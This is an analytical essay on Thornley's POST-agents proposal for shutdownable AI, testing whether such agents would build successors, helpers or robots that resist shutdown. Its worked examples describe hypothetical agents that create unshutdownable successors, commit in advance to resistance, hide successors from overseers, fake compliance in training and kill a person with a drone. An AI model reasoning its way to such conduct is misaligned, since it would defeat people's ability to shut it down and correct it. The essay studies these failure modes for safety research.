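# Would Thornley's POST-agents build successors or subagents that cannot be shut down?

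## What is a POST-agent, and why would it allow its own shutdown?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is the problem of designing an artificial agent that is good at pursuing goals and still lets people turn it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set up the problem in *Corrigibility*, and Thornley (2024) breaks it into three demands in *The shutdown problem*. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The hard part is making a competent agent that doesn't resist shutdown, since an agent that did nothing at all would never resist it.

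Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT who previously worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, proposes training an agent to have no preference about when it shuts down, so that it never gains by delaying shutdown. Critics reply that such an agent could allow its own shutdown and still leave behind another agent that would resist. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the agent lacks a preference about.

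Thornley first proposed the idea in a 2023 entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest, and published a long version in a February 2024 post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. The proposal was originally called the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and is now called the POST-Agents Proposal. Its fullest statement is Thornley's May 2025 paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, last revised in July 2026.

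### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent can achieve most goals better if it is still running, even though few goals include survival. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in 2021, in work that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews. Their agent can first enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or switch off permanently. Only the rooms lead to further choices. Agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid states like the off state, because entering one gives up every later option.

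One could try to train agents not to interfere with the shutdown button by punishing any attempt to do so. Thornley thinks this is worth doing but does not want to rely on it. Trainers may fail to notice some interference and so reward it, or the agent may learn to avoid only the particular tricks they punished. He therefore looks for something simpler to instil.

### Preferences with gaps

As Thornley uses the term "preference", an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered the two. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. This definition assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agent.

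An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. One is indifference, which any improvement to either option turns into a preference. If two envelopes each hold three dollar bills, you don't care which you get, but you would prefer one if it held a fourth bill. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. If you are torn between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown at given salaries, an extra dollar a year for the clown probably leaves you torn.

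The distinction matters because an agent without gaps can almost never be neutral about shutdown. To be useful at all, it must prefer some long lives to other long lives, say one that earns $10 to one that earns $9. Suppose it is indifferent between the $9 long life and some short life. Then it prefers the $10 long life to the short one, and has a reason to keep people away from the button. Make the long life a little worse instead, and it has a reason to get the button pressed. It can be exactly balanced between a given short life and at most one of the two long ones. (The dollar figures are only an illustration; the argument is the simple theorem in the 2024 post.)

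So Thornley gives up completeness, the assumption that an agent has no gaps. Call a possible life of the agent a trajectory: a sequence of states and actions, whose length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, and it has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of equal length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

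A paperclip-making POST-agent will reliably choose a two-step life with nine paperclips over a two-step life with eight. Between a one-step life with one paperclip and a two-step life with a million, it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. The clown analogy fails here, because a large enough salary would settle the matter for most people, whereas no improvement of any size makes a POST-agent prefer one length to another. Thornley sees no reason why preferential gaps should have a maximum size. The 2024 definition explicitly required a preferential gap between different lengths. The 2025 definition requires only a lack of preference, but the gaps still follow because the agent has preferences between lives of the same length. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents to satisfy POST by lowering the reward for repeatedly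 choosing the same length.

### From POST to Neutrality

Outside a training exercise, an agent can rarely choose a trajectory outright. It chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, and resisting shutdown mostly changes those probabilities. If a POST-agent chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths, it might also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown.

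Thornley replies that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero. If it did, and updated on evidence in the usual way, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept absurd bets against that length. So resisting shutdown might mean a 1% chance of being shut down at the next step and allowing it might mean a 99% chance, but the same lengths are possible either way. Thornley calls such options same-length lotteries, and POST does not forbid preferences between them.

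The 2024 post used a rule called Timestep Dominance for such choices. When lotteries X and Y leave the same shutdown times possible, X timestep-dominates Y if its expected total utility is at least as high as Y's given shutdown at each possible timestep, and higher given shutdown at some timestep. The rule is to prefer X whenever it timestep-dominates Y. The 2025 paper has a similar condition, Neutrality, which uses the agent's preferences instead of total utility. If X and Y are same-length lotteries, and the agent prefers X given some possible length and either prefers X or is indifferent given every other, then it reliably chooses X. So it never accepts a lottery that is worse given some lengths and better given none merely to change the probabilities of different lengths.

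In 2024 the rule was called Timestep Dominance, and agents were to be trained to follow it in addition to POST, which was supposed to make that training easier. In 2025 Thornley renamed the rule Neutrality and derived it from POST and some further conditions, which a competent agent could be expected to meet without special training.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference among several lotteries will not pay to shift probability between them, and his case that POST-agents would allow shutdown relies mainly on this condition. Suppose an ice cream shop is giving away a free scoop, a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. If the server offered to bias the wheel towards one flavour for a dollar, you would keep your dollar. It would be hard to make sense of someone who was happy to spin the wheel one day but paid to bias it the next. Training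 should also discourage such payments, since they waste the user's money when the user does not care which outcome occurs.

The derivation is then short:

1. Split any lottery into parts by length: what it yields if the trajectory has length 1, what it yields at length 2, and so on.
2. By POST, extended from trajectories to lotteries, the agent has no preference between parts of different lengths.
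3. Moving probability from one length to another is therefore moving it between things the agent has no preference between.
4. By the condition about bribes, the agent will not accept a worse result at any length in exchange for such a move.

The argument is valid, but a trained agent might not satisfy the condition about bribes in every case. Thornley gives a plausible account, based on competence and training, of why it would, but he doesn't prove it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 discussion of the proposal, uses "Neutrality" differently, for a training score that is highest when an agent gives every available length the same probability.

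### Allow or Resist

Thornley's central example assumes that alignment has otherwise failed. The agent cares only about paperclips, and it recognises that people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and will probably be off at the next step. If it resists, it gives up that paperclip but will probably stay on and make two later.

| | Chance of length 1 | Paperclips at length 1 | Chance of length 2 | Paperclips at length 2 | Expected total |
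|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists, because resisting yields an expected 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips and allowing shutdown yields (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible length of its life. If its life has length 1, allowing yields 1 paperclip and resisting yields 0. If its life has length 2, allowing yields 3 and resisting yields 2. Allowing is better at both lengths, so the agent reliably allows shutdown. The only advantage of resisting is a better chance of the longer life, which a POST-agent does not prefer.

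This reasoning looks like a well-known fallacy. The philosopher James Joyce describes a shady character who offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you'd rather not have paid. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes the smashing much less likely. Thornley answers that the reasoning fails in Joyce's case only because you would rather pay $10 and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. The POST-agent has no such preference, since the two outcomes it would have to rank are lives of different lengths. This answer seems right, but the reasoning would be fallacious again if the agent had even a slight preference between lives of different lengths, which POST rules out.

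### Neutrality+ and its price

Neutrality settles only the cases in which one option is at least as good at every length. Many ordinary choices are not like that. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. Spending is better at length 1 and investing is better at length 2, so Neutrality gives no verdict. To fill the space, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some standard conditions on rational preference. For same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

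Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is what X yields if the trajectory has length i, and uᵢ is the agent's utility function for that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the chance of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves the chances out. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and spending scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Training can also set how much a dollar counts at each length, which lets the agent behave as if long trajectories were likely. It still behaves as if it could not change how likely they are. The July 2026 abstract describes Neutrality+ the same way.

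The drawback is that a POST-agent can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns $1 now and theft earns $2, but theft makes shutdown at the next step 99% likely and work makes it only 1% likely. Surviving that step earns a further $100. The expected total is about $100 for work and $3 for theft, but theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down, so the agent steals. Thornley offers the reassurance that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

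### The premise that resisting costs something

To extend the argument from Allow and Resist to real cases, Thornley needs the premise that, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has some way of allowing it that is better given some length and no worse given any. Thornley argues that resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for what it values. In 2024 Thornley proposed the premise as a hypothesis about all cases. The 2025 paper says it holds "almost always" and discusses exceptions.

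One exception is an agent that blocks its shutdown by accident. Suppose a paperclip-making agent builds its factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent gives up nothing to block the button, so the premise fails. The result therefore concerns deliberate resistance. Thornley's remedy for accidents is to have several ways of shutting the agent down.

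The other, more awkward exception arises when an agent that resists and survives takes this as a sign of its own power. In the earlier example, suppose such an agent expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is then worse at length 1 (0 against 1) but better at length 2 (10 against 3), so Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent might then expect to make 11 paperclips. It would therefore prefer the feeble effort, which raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001. These numbers are stipulated, and the reply works only if surviving after a feeble effort is more encouraging and the effort itself is nearly useless. Thornley adds that people can make resistance less attractive to agents, for instance by training in even a patchy aversion to it or by pledging not to trade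 with agents that resist.

### Shutdownable, not corrigible

Thornley claims that POST-agents are shutdownable, which is less than Soares and colleagues wanted. They wanted a "corrigible" system, one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. As Thornley reads them, a corrigible agent also repairs a broken shutdown button, lets people modify it, and keeps all these behaviors when it changes itself or creates other agents. Neutrality does not ensure these further behaviors and can even discourage them. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, repairing the button uses resources and does little except make early shutdown more likely, so the reasoning that stops the agent from spending resources to break the button also stops it from spending them to repair one.

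The definition of length sets a further limit. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the agent's receipt of a specific signal to shut itself down. A robot hit by a car has not received that signal, so the time after the crash still counts towards its trajectory's length, though the robot can do nothing useful with it. A neutral robot can therefore have good reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. By the same definition, a trajectory ends when the agent receives its own signal, even if other agents are still running.

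## Why might it build a successor that cannot be shut down?

Soares and colleagues wanted any agent built by a corrigible agent to be corrigible too. Otherwise, people could shut down the first agent and find a second one continuing the same work and ignoring its own shutdown button.

*The Shutdown Problem* lists this requirement among the issues still to address, and Thornley says there that he is uncertain about much of his answer. In the comments on that post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a paperclip-making agent that cares about the long-run number of paperclips and builds a successor to keep making them. Once the successor exists, shutting down the original agent has no effect on the total. In the 2025 paper, Thornley accepts that an agent might build other agents simply because more agents can make more paperclips, and that these agents might resist shutdown.

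When Thornley posted the paper online in September 2025, a reader asked whether anything could stop such an agent from preferring to create agents that resist shutdown. The reader also wanted an agent that is going to create others anyway to make sure they don't resist, not merely be indifferent about whether they do. Thornley conceded the main point: "Ensuring that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents is hard." He added that copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide that it was building other agents.

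An agent that prefers successors that resist shutdown will use extra resources to build them. An agent that is indifferent between successors that resist shutdown and successors that allow it will build whichever kind takes fewer resources, so people are safe from it only if that is the kind that allows shutdown.

### What Neutrality leaves open

Neutrality only stops the agent from making sacrifices to change how long its own life is likely to be, and building a successor need not change that. But a successor can change how much the agent achieves within a life of a given length, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality chooses the better result when the length is the same.

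Suppose a paperclip-maker can build either a successor that stops when its maker does or one that can't be shut down. Building the second uses up one more paperclip than building the first, however long the maker ends up running.

| | Paperclips before the maker's shutdown | Paperclips afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdownable successor | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unshutdownable successor | 4 | 6 | 10 |

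If the maker cares about all the paperclips, the comparison is 10 against 5 at every length, and Neutrality requires it to build the successor that can't be shut down. If it cares only about paperclips made before its own shutdown, the comparison is 4 against 5, and Neutrality requires it to build the successor that can be shut down. In both cases, the maker satisfies POST and lets people turn it off.

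Thornley discusses new agents under accidental resistance, alongside the example of a factory that happens to stand on the shutdown button. In both cases, the agent isn't trying to protect itself. But the factory's position on the button doesn't help it make paperclips, so a second button somewhere else solves the problem. The successor makes its six extra paperclips only because people can't stop it, so its maker has a reason to prepare it for the second button too.

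This also weakens the fallback that makes POST attractive. *The Shutdown Problem* admits that training may still give an agent bad preferences, but argues that these will only be preferences between lives of the same length, so people could shut the agent down and try again. But the choice between the two successors is also between lives of the same length, so bad preferences could lead the agent to build the one that cannot be shut down. That successor would keep running after people shut down the agent.

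### Not caring about what happens afterwards

Thornley's answer in 2024 was to train POST-agents not to care about what happens after their own shutdown. The argument has three steps:

1. Corrigible and incorrigible subagents behave in much the same way until people want the agent and its subagents to shut down.
2. A POST-agent knows that it won't resist, so it expects to be off soon after that point.
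3. If it doesn't care about anything later, it doesn't care about the only period in which the two kinds of subagent differ.

The agent would then have little reason to build incorrigible subagents. Thornley did not think this was enough, and expected that developers would also have to train the agent to create only corrigible subagents as a goal in its own right. He argued that this training would be easier if the agent had little reason to do otherwise.

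It is unclear whether the paperclip-maker in the 2025 paper already satisfies the condition. Thornley writes each of its possible lives as a list of the paperclips made at each step, ending with "shutdown", so the list has no place for paperclips that a successor makes later. The 2024 post likewise adds up utility only until shutdown. But Thornley also describes this agent as caring only about creating paperclips and preferring whichever life results in more of them. A life can result in paperclips after it ends, for example by leaving a factory running. Both readings are consistent with POST, because both concern preferences between lives of equal length. Thornley's notation therefore builds in the assumption that the agent doesn't care about paperclips made after shutdown, but training would have to make that true to answer the successor objection.

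It also adds to what developers must get right. Thornley argues for POST on the grounds that it lets the agent have almost any preferences between lives of the same length. The paper excludes only preferences under which the agent would give up nothing by resisting shutdown, which in practice means valuing resistance for its own sake. To meet the successor objection with the 2024 answer, developers must also exclude every preference about what happens after shutdown. This much larger class includes the most natural reading of "make as many paperclips as possible".

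#### How would anyone train it?

The 2024 post says that developers will need to find a way to do this, but doesn't propose one. The existing method, used in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), only teaches an agent to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. An agent could learn that perfectly and still care a great deal about what its successors do.

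The training set-up might indirectly make the agent less likely to build such a successor. In the design in *The Shutdown Problem*, every training episode ends with a notice that shutdown is about to occur, and the trainers erase the agent's memory before the next one. If they reward only what happens during the episode, the agent never gains by caring about anything later, but it might come to care anyway. Thornley quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's worry that training a model on long, ambitious tasks may give it goals that reach beyond the episode.

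A more direct method would be to offer the agent the choice in the table above and reward it for taking five paperclips now rather than four now and six after shutdown. This resembles Thornley's plan for training agents to satisfy Timestep Dominance, and the trainers would not have to judge which successors are dangerous. But the agent has to believe that the later paperclips would really be made. And if it already cares about them, it may take the five in training so that the trainers don't change its goals. Thornley argues that POST training avoids this kind of deception because the agent never learns to prefer longer lives and so has no such preference to hide. He concedes that an agent might still deceive people to protect its preferences between lives of the same length, and a preference about what happens after shutdown is one of those.

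#### Could such an agent do useful long-term work?

An agent with no preferences about anything after its shutdown could still do useful work, as long as the benefits come while it is running. Thornley's investing agent, for instance, collects its return before shutdown. But the benefits of plenty of useful work come later. Suppose a company runs such an agent for a week to write its payroll software and then turns it off. The agent wouldn't care whether the software pays people correctly next month. It also wouldn't mind taking out a company loan that falls due the day after shutdown.

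Trainers could make the agent care about things they can check before shutdown, such as test results or an engineer's opinion of the code. They would then get good test results, but the software would sometimes be bad. This loss would be small for an agent that runs for years and large for one that runs for an afternoon.

#### Subagents that work alongside it

An agent that meets the condition may still have a reason to build a subagent that resists shutdown. The first step of the 2024 argument assumes that people want to shut down the agent and its subagents together, but they might want to shut down one troublesome subagent and keep the agent that built it.

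Suppose the maker's life will last one step or two, and a helper makes five paperclips per step. If the maker's life lasts two steps, there is a 50% chance that people turn off the helper after the first. A helper that would resist being turned off takes one extra paperclip to build.

| | Paperclips if the maker's life has length 1 | Expected paperclips if it has length 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
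| Shutdownable helper | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Helper that resists | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, because each helper is better at one length. Under Neutrality+, if a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, the agent chooses the helper that resists shutdown. In this illustration, every paperclip appears before the maker's own shutdown, so an agent that cared about nothing after its own shutdown would make the same choice.

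The second step has a related weakness. It relies on the agent expecting to be shut down soon after people want this, but a neutral agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time. If there is a 1% chance that people ask for a shutdown and the agent runs for another year anyway, it still considers that long life separately, and a subagent that keeps working through the year may do better in it.

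### A robot that resists on the agent's behalf

Thornley describes another case, adapted from an example by Soares and colleagues, in which an agent gains by building something that resists shutdown. Here too, all the gains come before the agent's own shutdown.

A money-making agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps and sees the result of a coin toss at the first. If the coin lands heads, it will reach a third step, earn nothing there, and then shut down. If it lands tails, people will probably shut the agent down before the third step, but if they don't, it will earn another $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. (The January 2026 version of the paper has the robot resisting after heads, but its figures make sense only if the robot resists after tails.)

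| | Heads: length 3, $2 | Tails, early shutdown: length 2, $2 | Tails, no early shutdown: length 3, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Build | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent's life has length 2, it earns $2 either way. If its life has length 3, its expected earnings are:

- without the robot, (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = $2.50
- with the robot, (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 = $3.33

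The robot moves lucky cases from the short lives to the long lives, which raises the average for long lives. The average for short lives stays the same because each is worth $2. Building the robot is therefore better at one length and no worse at the other, so Neutrality requires it as long as the robot is free. Soares and colleagues called this sort of behaviour "managing the news". An agent can also do the reverse, arranging to be shut down after bad news.

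Thornley points out that the agent can do this only by committing itself in advance. Once it has seen the coin land tails, resisting looks like any other attempt to avoid shutdown. In the paper's figures for that moment, allowing shutdown earns $1 in a short life and $4 in a long one, while resisting earns $0 and $3, so the agent allows shutdown. The agent gains from the robot because the robot will resist when the agent itself no longer would. A robot with the agent's own preferences wouldn't resist either, so it would be useless for this purpose.

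The agent could also make the commitment by changing itself. Thornley notes that neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z. An agent that violates Independence may be open to a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so it may have a reason to change its preferences. If the new preferences favoured resisting shutdown, the agent would have become the successor that people were worried about. Thornley grants that this is a concern and gives the same replies as for the robot.

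#### How much would the robot have to cost?

Thornley's main reply is that commitments use up resources. In his example, the robot costs $1 at the first step. If the agent builds it, the agent expects $1 in a short life and $2.33 in a long one, compared with $2 and $2.50 if it doesn't. He says that Neutrality+ rules out building the robot, but at this price plain Neutrality already does, since building is worse in both the short life and the long one.

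A smaller cost would be enough. Let the robot cost c dollars, and let a dollar count equally at both lengths. Neutrality+ rejects it when

(2 − c) + (3.33 − c) < 2 + 2.50

which means when c is more than about $0.42. The gain of $0.83 appears only in the long life, but the agent pays the cost in both. Plain Neutrality is silent for any cost between zero and $0.83.

Training the agent to act as if long lives are likely can raise the threshold, and developers may want to do this because it makes the agent more patient. If a dollar counts nine times as much in the long life as in the short one, the robot has to cost more than $0.75 for the agent to reject it. A larger prize can also raise the threshold. If the prize is $3,000 instead of $3 and everything else stays the same, including the equal weights, the threshold rises to about $417, or 14% of the prize. Thornley is right that any commitment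 uses some resources, but that only stops Neutrality from requiring it. Neutrality+ rules out the commitment only if it uses substantial resources compared with what the agent could gain, and a capable agent may be able to set up a program that resists on its behalf using very few.

Thornley claims that the agent would usually make cheap commitments openly. He adds that the agent can do even better by arranging to shut itself down after anything except the best news. Suppose this arrangement is free and works in 98% of the cases where the coin lands heads. Almost all the long lives are then lucky ones, and their average rises to $4.73 without the robot and $4.93 with it. The robot's advantage falls from 83 cents to 20, so with equal weights the agent will build it only if it costs less than 10 cents.

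Thornley calls this kind of commitment fairly benign. It is safer than resisting, though an agent that turns itself off after all but the best news would not be very useful. He adds that even if the agent also builds the robot, it will resist only as often as the very best news arrives. That is reassuring when such news is rare, but in the coin example it arrives half the time.

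## Would it pay to build one in secret?

People can stop an agent that builds a successor openly, provided they notice before it finishes. Thornley thinks they probably would notice in time, because a POST-agent won't give up anything to hide the attempt just to delay its own shutdown.

This claim is about spending resources on secrecy. Thornley doesn't claim that the agent would refuse to spend resources on a subagent that resists shutdown, and a paperclip-maker that cares about its long-run total may well do so. His reply works as long as hiding a successor does nothing for the agent except keep it running longer.

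In Thornley's example, the agent can build the robot that resists shutdown on its behalf, either secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents. If it builds the robot openly, people will almost certainly shut the agent down at once, before it earns anything.

| | Chance of immediate shutdown | Earnings at length 2 | Expected earnings at length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build covertly | 0.01 | $1.00 | $2.33 |
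| Build openly | 0.99 | $1.50 | $2.83 |

The covert robot leaves the agent with about $2.18 on average over all lengths, and the open one leaves it with about 3 cents. A neutral agent still builds the open one, because it earns 50 cents more than the covert one at both of the longer lengths and the same at the shortest.

Thornley made a similar argument in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem*. A reader had imagined two agents paying each other to resist shutdown, so that resisting became profitable. Thornley took the worry seriously, but replied that the agent making the offer wouldn't spend resources to hide it. People could then notice the offer and shut that agent down, leaving nobody to pay the other for resisting.

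Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained to satisfy POST were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down, even in tests unlike their training. But an agent that wouldn't give something up to run longer might still do so to keep a secret, if secrecy got it something else.

The robot example doesn't allow for that. In Thornley's figures, if people see the robot and leave the agent running, the robot works exactly as well as one that nobody saw.

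### Greenblatt's stealthy successor

Ryan Greenblatt denies this assumption in his objection in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem*. In his example, a paperclip-maker can build its successor secretly or in whatever way is most convenient. The successor has no shutdown button, though it won't spend resources to protect the paperclip-maker from shutdown.

If people find out about the successor, they will shut down the maker and fight the successor. A neutral maker doesn't care about being shut down. But the fighting reduces the number of paperclips even in a life where people never shut the maker down, so stealth gets the maker more paperclips in a life of the same length. Neutrality therefore doesn't rule out using resources to keep the successor secret.

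Greenblatt called this a "worst case theory counterexample". He argued that if the guarantee fails in one case, it probably fails in others, and he didn't insist that the details were realistic.

Thornley called it a nice point and said he planned to think more about such issues, but he also gave a partial answer. If the agent openly does what it wants and people don't shut it down, that "seems like good news for the agent's future prospects", because it suggests that people are more willing to cooperate than the agent had thought. They may then leave the successor alone too, in which case the effort of hiding it would be wasted.

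Greenblatt replied, "Maybe?" He found it extremely unclear what the main reason would be for people not shutting down an AI they had caught misbehaving. They might approve of the successor, or they might have tried to shut down its maker and failed, in which case they are presumably still fighting.

### What would survival be evidence of?

Consider an example with invented numbers. If shutdown comes early, before the successor is finished, hiding it loses one paperclip for no benefit. If shutdown comes late, a hidden successor brings the total to 8 paperclips. An open one brings it to 10 if people tolerate it, which has probability q, and to 2 if they fight it.

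| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Expected paperclips if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build openly | 1 | 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q | 3 + 8q |
| Build stealthily | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Neutrality requires openness only if q is at least 3/4, since openness is then at least as good in the late case and better in the early one. Below 3/4, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+, if a paperclip counts equally in both cases, the agent picks stealth when 3 + 8q < 8, that is, when q is below 5/8. Training the agent to be patient raises this threshold a little, to about 0.74 if paperclips count nine times as much in the late case.

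The table may also understate the gains from secrecy. If shutdown comes early but just after the successor is finished, a maker that cares about the long-run total gains from secrecy in that case too, because the successor keeps running and nobody knows to fight it.

It would be easy to read q as a measure of how tolerant people are, and to conclude that it must be tiny. But q is the chance that people tolerate the successor *given that they saw it and the maker is still running*. Suppose that people who see the successor accept it 2% of the time, and otherwise try to shut down the maker and fight the successor. If 0.5% of their attempts on the maker fail, then

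q = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.80

and the maker builds openly. If 2% of their attempts fail, q drops to about 0.51 and the maker builds stealthily. People object 98% of the time in both cases. The maker's choice depends on how tolerance compares with failed shutdowns, and both are rare.

This makes Thornley's answer stronger than it first looks. An agent can be nearly certain that people will object and still have no reason to build in secret, as long as their objections nearly always lead to its shutdown. A more reliable shutdown button therefore reduces the incentive for secrecy. Repeated shutdown attempts also help if they fail independently. With a 10% failure rate, q is only 0.17 after the agent survives one attempt, but 0.95 after it survives three. If the attempts fail because the button is broken, the agent learns almost nothing from surviving the third that it didn't learn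 from surviving the first.

### Giving weight to cases that almost never happen

Greenblatt objected more broadly that the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects in situations that training will never include. Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length is, so a length with a one-in-a-thousand chance can count as much as one that is nearly certain.

Greenblatt considered a possible fix, in which people would commit, with some tiny probability, to leaving the AI running and letting it do as it likes. If that commitment explained most of the cases in which people see the successor and don't shut down the maker, q would be close to 1 and stealth would be pointless. He didn't recommend this. He thought that if developers could make an AI care about such a remote possibility, and could get humanity to honour the commitment, they could solve the safety problem more simply. They could train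 the AI to predict what people would have wanted it to do in the unlikely event that humanity had agreed not to build AI before solving alignment. He doubted that either scheme would work in practice. People would also have to honour the commitment more often than shutdowns fail, which would mean letting a dangerous successor run.

Thornley answered that agents that maximise expected utility must, strictly speaking, also consider very unlikely cases, and that both kinds of agent can use rules of thumb. The two are less alike in this respect than he suggests. A maximiser that misjudges a one-in-a-thousand case usually loses little, because it multiplies the stakes by one in a thousand, whereas a neutral agent that misjudges the same case may choose differently as a result.

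His more interesting suggestion is that the agent might start with a rough rule against giving anything up to change its chances of shutdown at different times, because trainers would lower its reward whenever it did so. On reflection it might replace that rule with Timestep Dominance, the 2024 version of Neutrality. For stealthy successors, the rough rule could easily be safer, because an agent might apply it to every sacrifice made for secrecy without considering what else the secrecy achieves. Timestep Dominance takes those other effects into account and sometimes permits the sacrifice. Thornley said that Timestep Dominance would keep the agent shutdownable at least where the unlikely cases turn out favourably, and he agreed that it was unclear how often they would.

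### The 2025 paper's replies

The 2025 paper discusses this kind of problem using the example of the paperclip-maker that treats surviving resistance as a sign of its own power. Thornley credits Greenblatt and the philosopher Christian Tarsney with suggesting such situations, and notes that the problem can arise even if the agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence. The agent only has to consider what would be true if its life had a certain length.

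Neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists shutdown in that example, and the paper doesn't analyze the example further. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

Thornley expects the situation to be rare in practice. An agent that allows shutdown and keeps running anyway also gets the good news that people are willing to let it pursue its goals. He expects this to matter more than news about its power, since he expects agents to be less sure about people than about themselves. He adds that both kinds of news matter less as the agent learns more about people and its own power, while resistance always uses up resources.

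Greenblatt's successor is harder to dismiss in this way. Suppose the maker becomes certain that people would fight any successor they found. The maker then learns nothing new about them from its survival, and q is 0. Stealth still benefits the maker, because it prevents an actual fight. Learning more about people removes the incentive for stealth only if the maker learns that they would tolerate the successor or would reliably shut down the maker.

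Thornley's reply that such an agent would resist only feebly applies much better to stealth. Suppose a low-effort attempt at secrecy works one time in five, and the maker always keeps running if nobody notices. If people do notice, it keeps running about 4% of the time, as in the example with a 2% failure rate. Then the secret holds in about 86% of the cases where the maker keeps running. Perfect secrecy would raise that only to 100%, so the maker has little reason to put in the extra effort. It would choose the low-effort attempt, and people would discover the successor four times in five.

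Developers could also train the agent to dislike concealment, much as Thornley recommends training it to dislike resisting shutdown. The dislike wouldn't have to be overwhelming, because it would count at every length. In the table above, if q is 1/4, openness scores 5 and stealth scores 8, so a dislike equivalent to losing more than 1.5 paperclips at each length would make the agent build openly.

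### The drone

A second reader raised the issue again in 2025 with a cruder example. A paperclip-making agent wants to build a factory where somebody is standing, and it might send a drone to kill the person. Other people would want to take the drone down. By hiding its plan from them, the agent could carry it out with fewer resources, even if it didn't care at all about its own shutdown.

Thornley accepted that the agent would build the drone if that were the best option with its chances of shutdown held fixed. He thought this a minor downside as long as the agent built it openly and with few resources, since people could then notice and shut the agent down. He said secrecy would be worth something only if there were a significant probability that people would take down the drone and leave the AI running. He found that implausible because "we'll probably just shut down the AI."

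Greenblatt's example relies on this same condition, which Thornley states more clearly here than in 2024. People would probably shut the AI down, but a neutral agent ignores that probability, so his answer depends on the cases where they don't. It succeeds if people who object to the drone shut down the AI so reliably that, whenever the AI is still running, they most likely had no objection.

The reader also worried that an agent trained to get around obstacles might treat shutdown as one more obstacle. Thornley agreed that "we're in trouble" if an AI values resisting shutdown for its own sake, but he expected training on POST and Neutrality+ to teach the agent to get around other obstacles without resisting shutdown. He compared this to fine-tuning a model to misbehave when it sees "2024". The model may also start to misbehave when it sees "2023", but trainers can prevent that by also training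 it to behave well in that case.

#### When the creation can run on its own

With the drone, it is natural to shut down the AI first, especially if the AI is flying it. But shutting down the maker would not stop a successor that runs independently. People would have to deal with the successor directly, and they might have good reasons to leave the maker on meanwhile. The maker may know how the successor works and what it is likely to do next. It also isn't resisting anybody, so shutting it down may not seem urgent.

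In these cases people fight the creation but leave its maker running, which lowers q. If people keep the maker running in even 2% of the cases where they object, q falls as much as if 2% of their shutdowns had failed. Developers could adopt a strict rule of shutting down the maker first whenever they find an unauthorised successor. This would make openness more attractive, but developers would lose the maker's help when they most needed it.

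#### Would people notice in time?

An agent that won't spend resources to hide a successor also has no particular reason to announce one. It builds in the most efficient way, which may happen to be inconspicuous. Thornley allows for this in the case of the robot, and says only that the most efficient way is likely to be overt. That seems right for a factory full of new machines, but it is less obvious for software, which an agent may be able to start during ordinary work.

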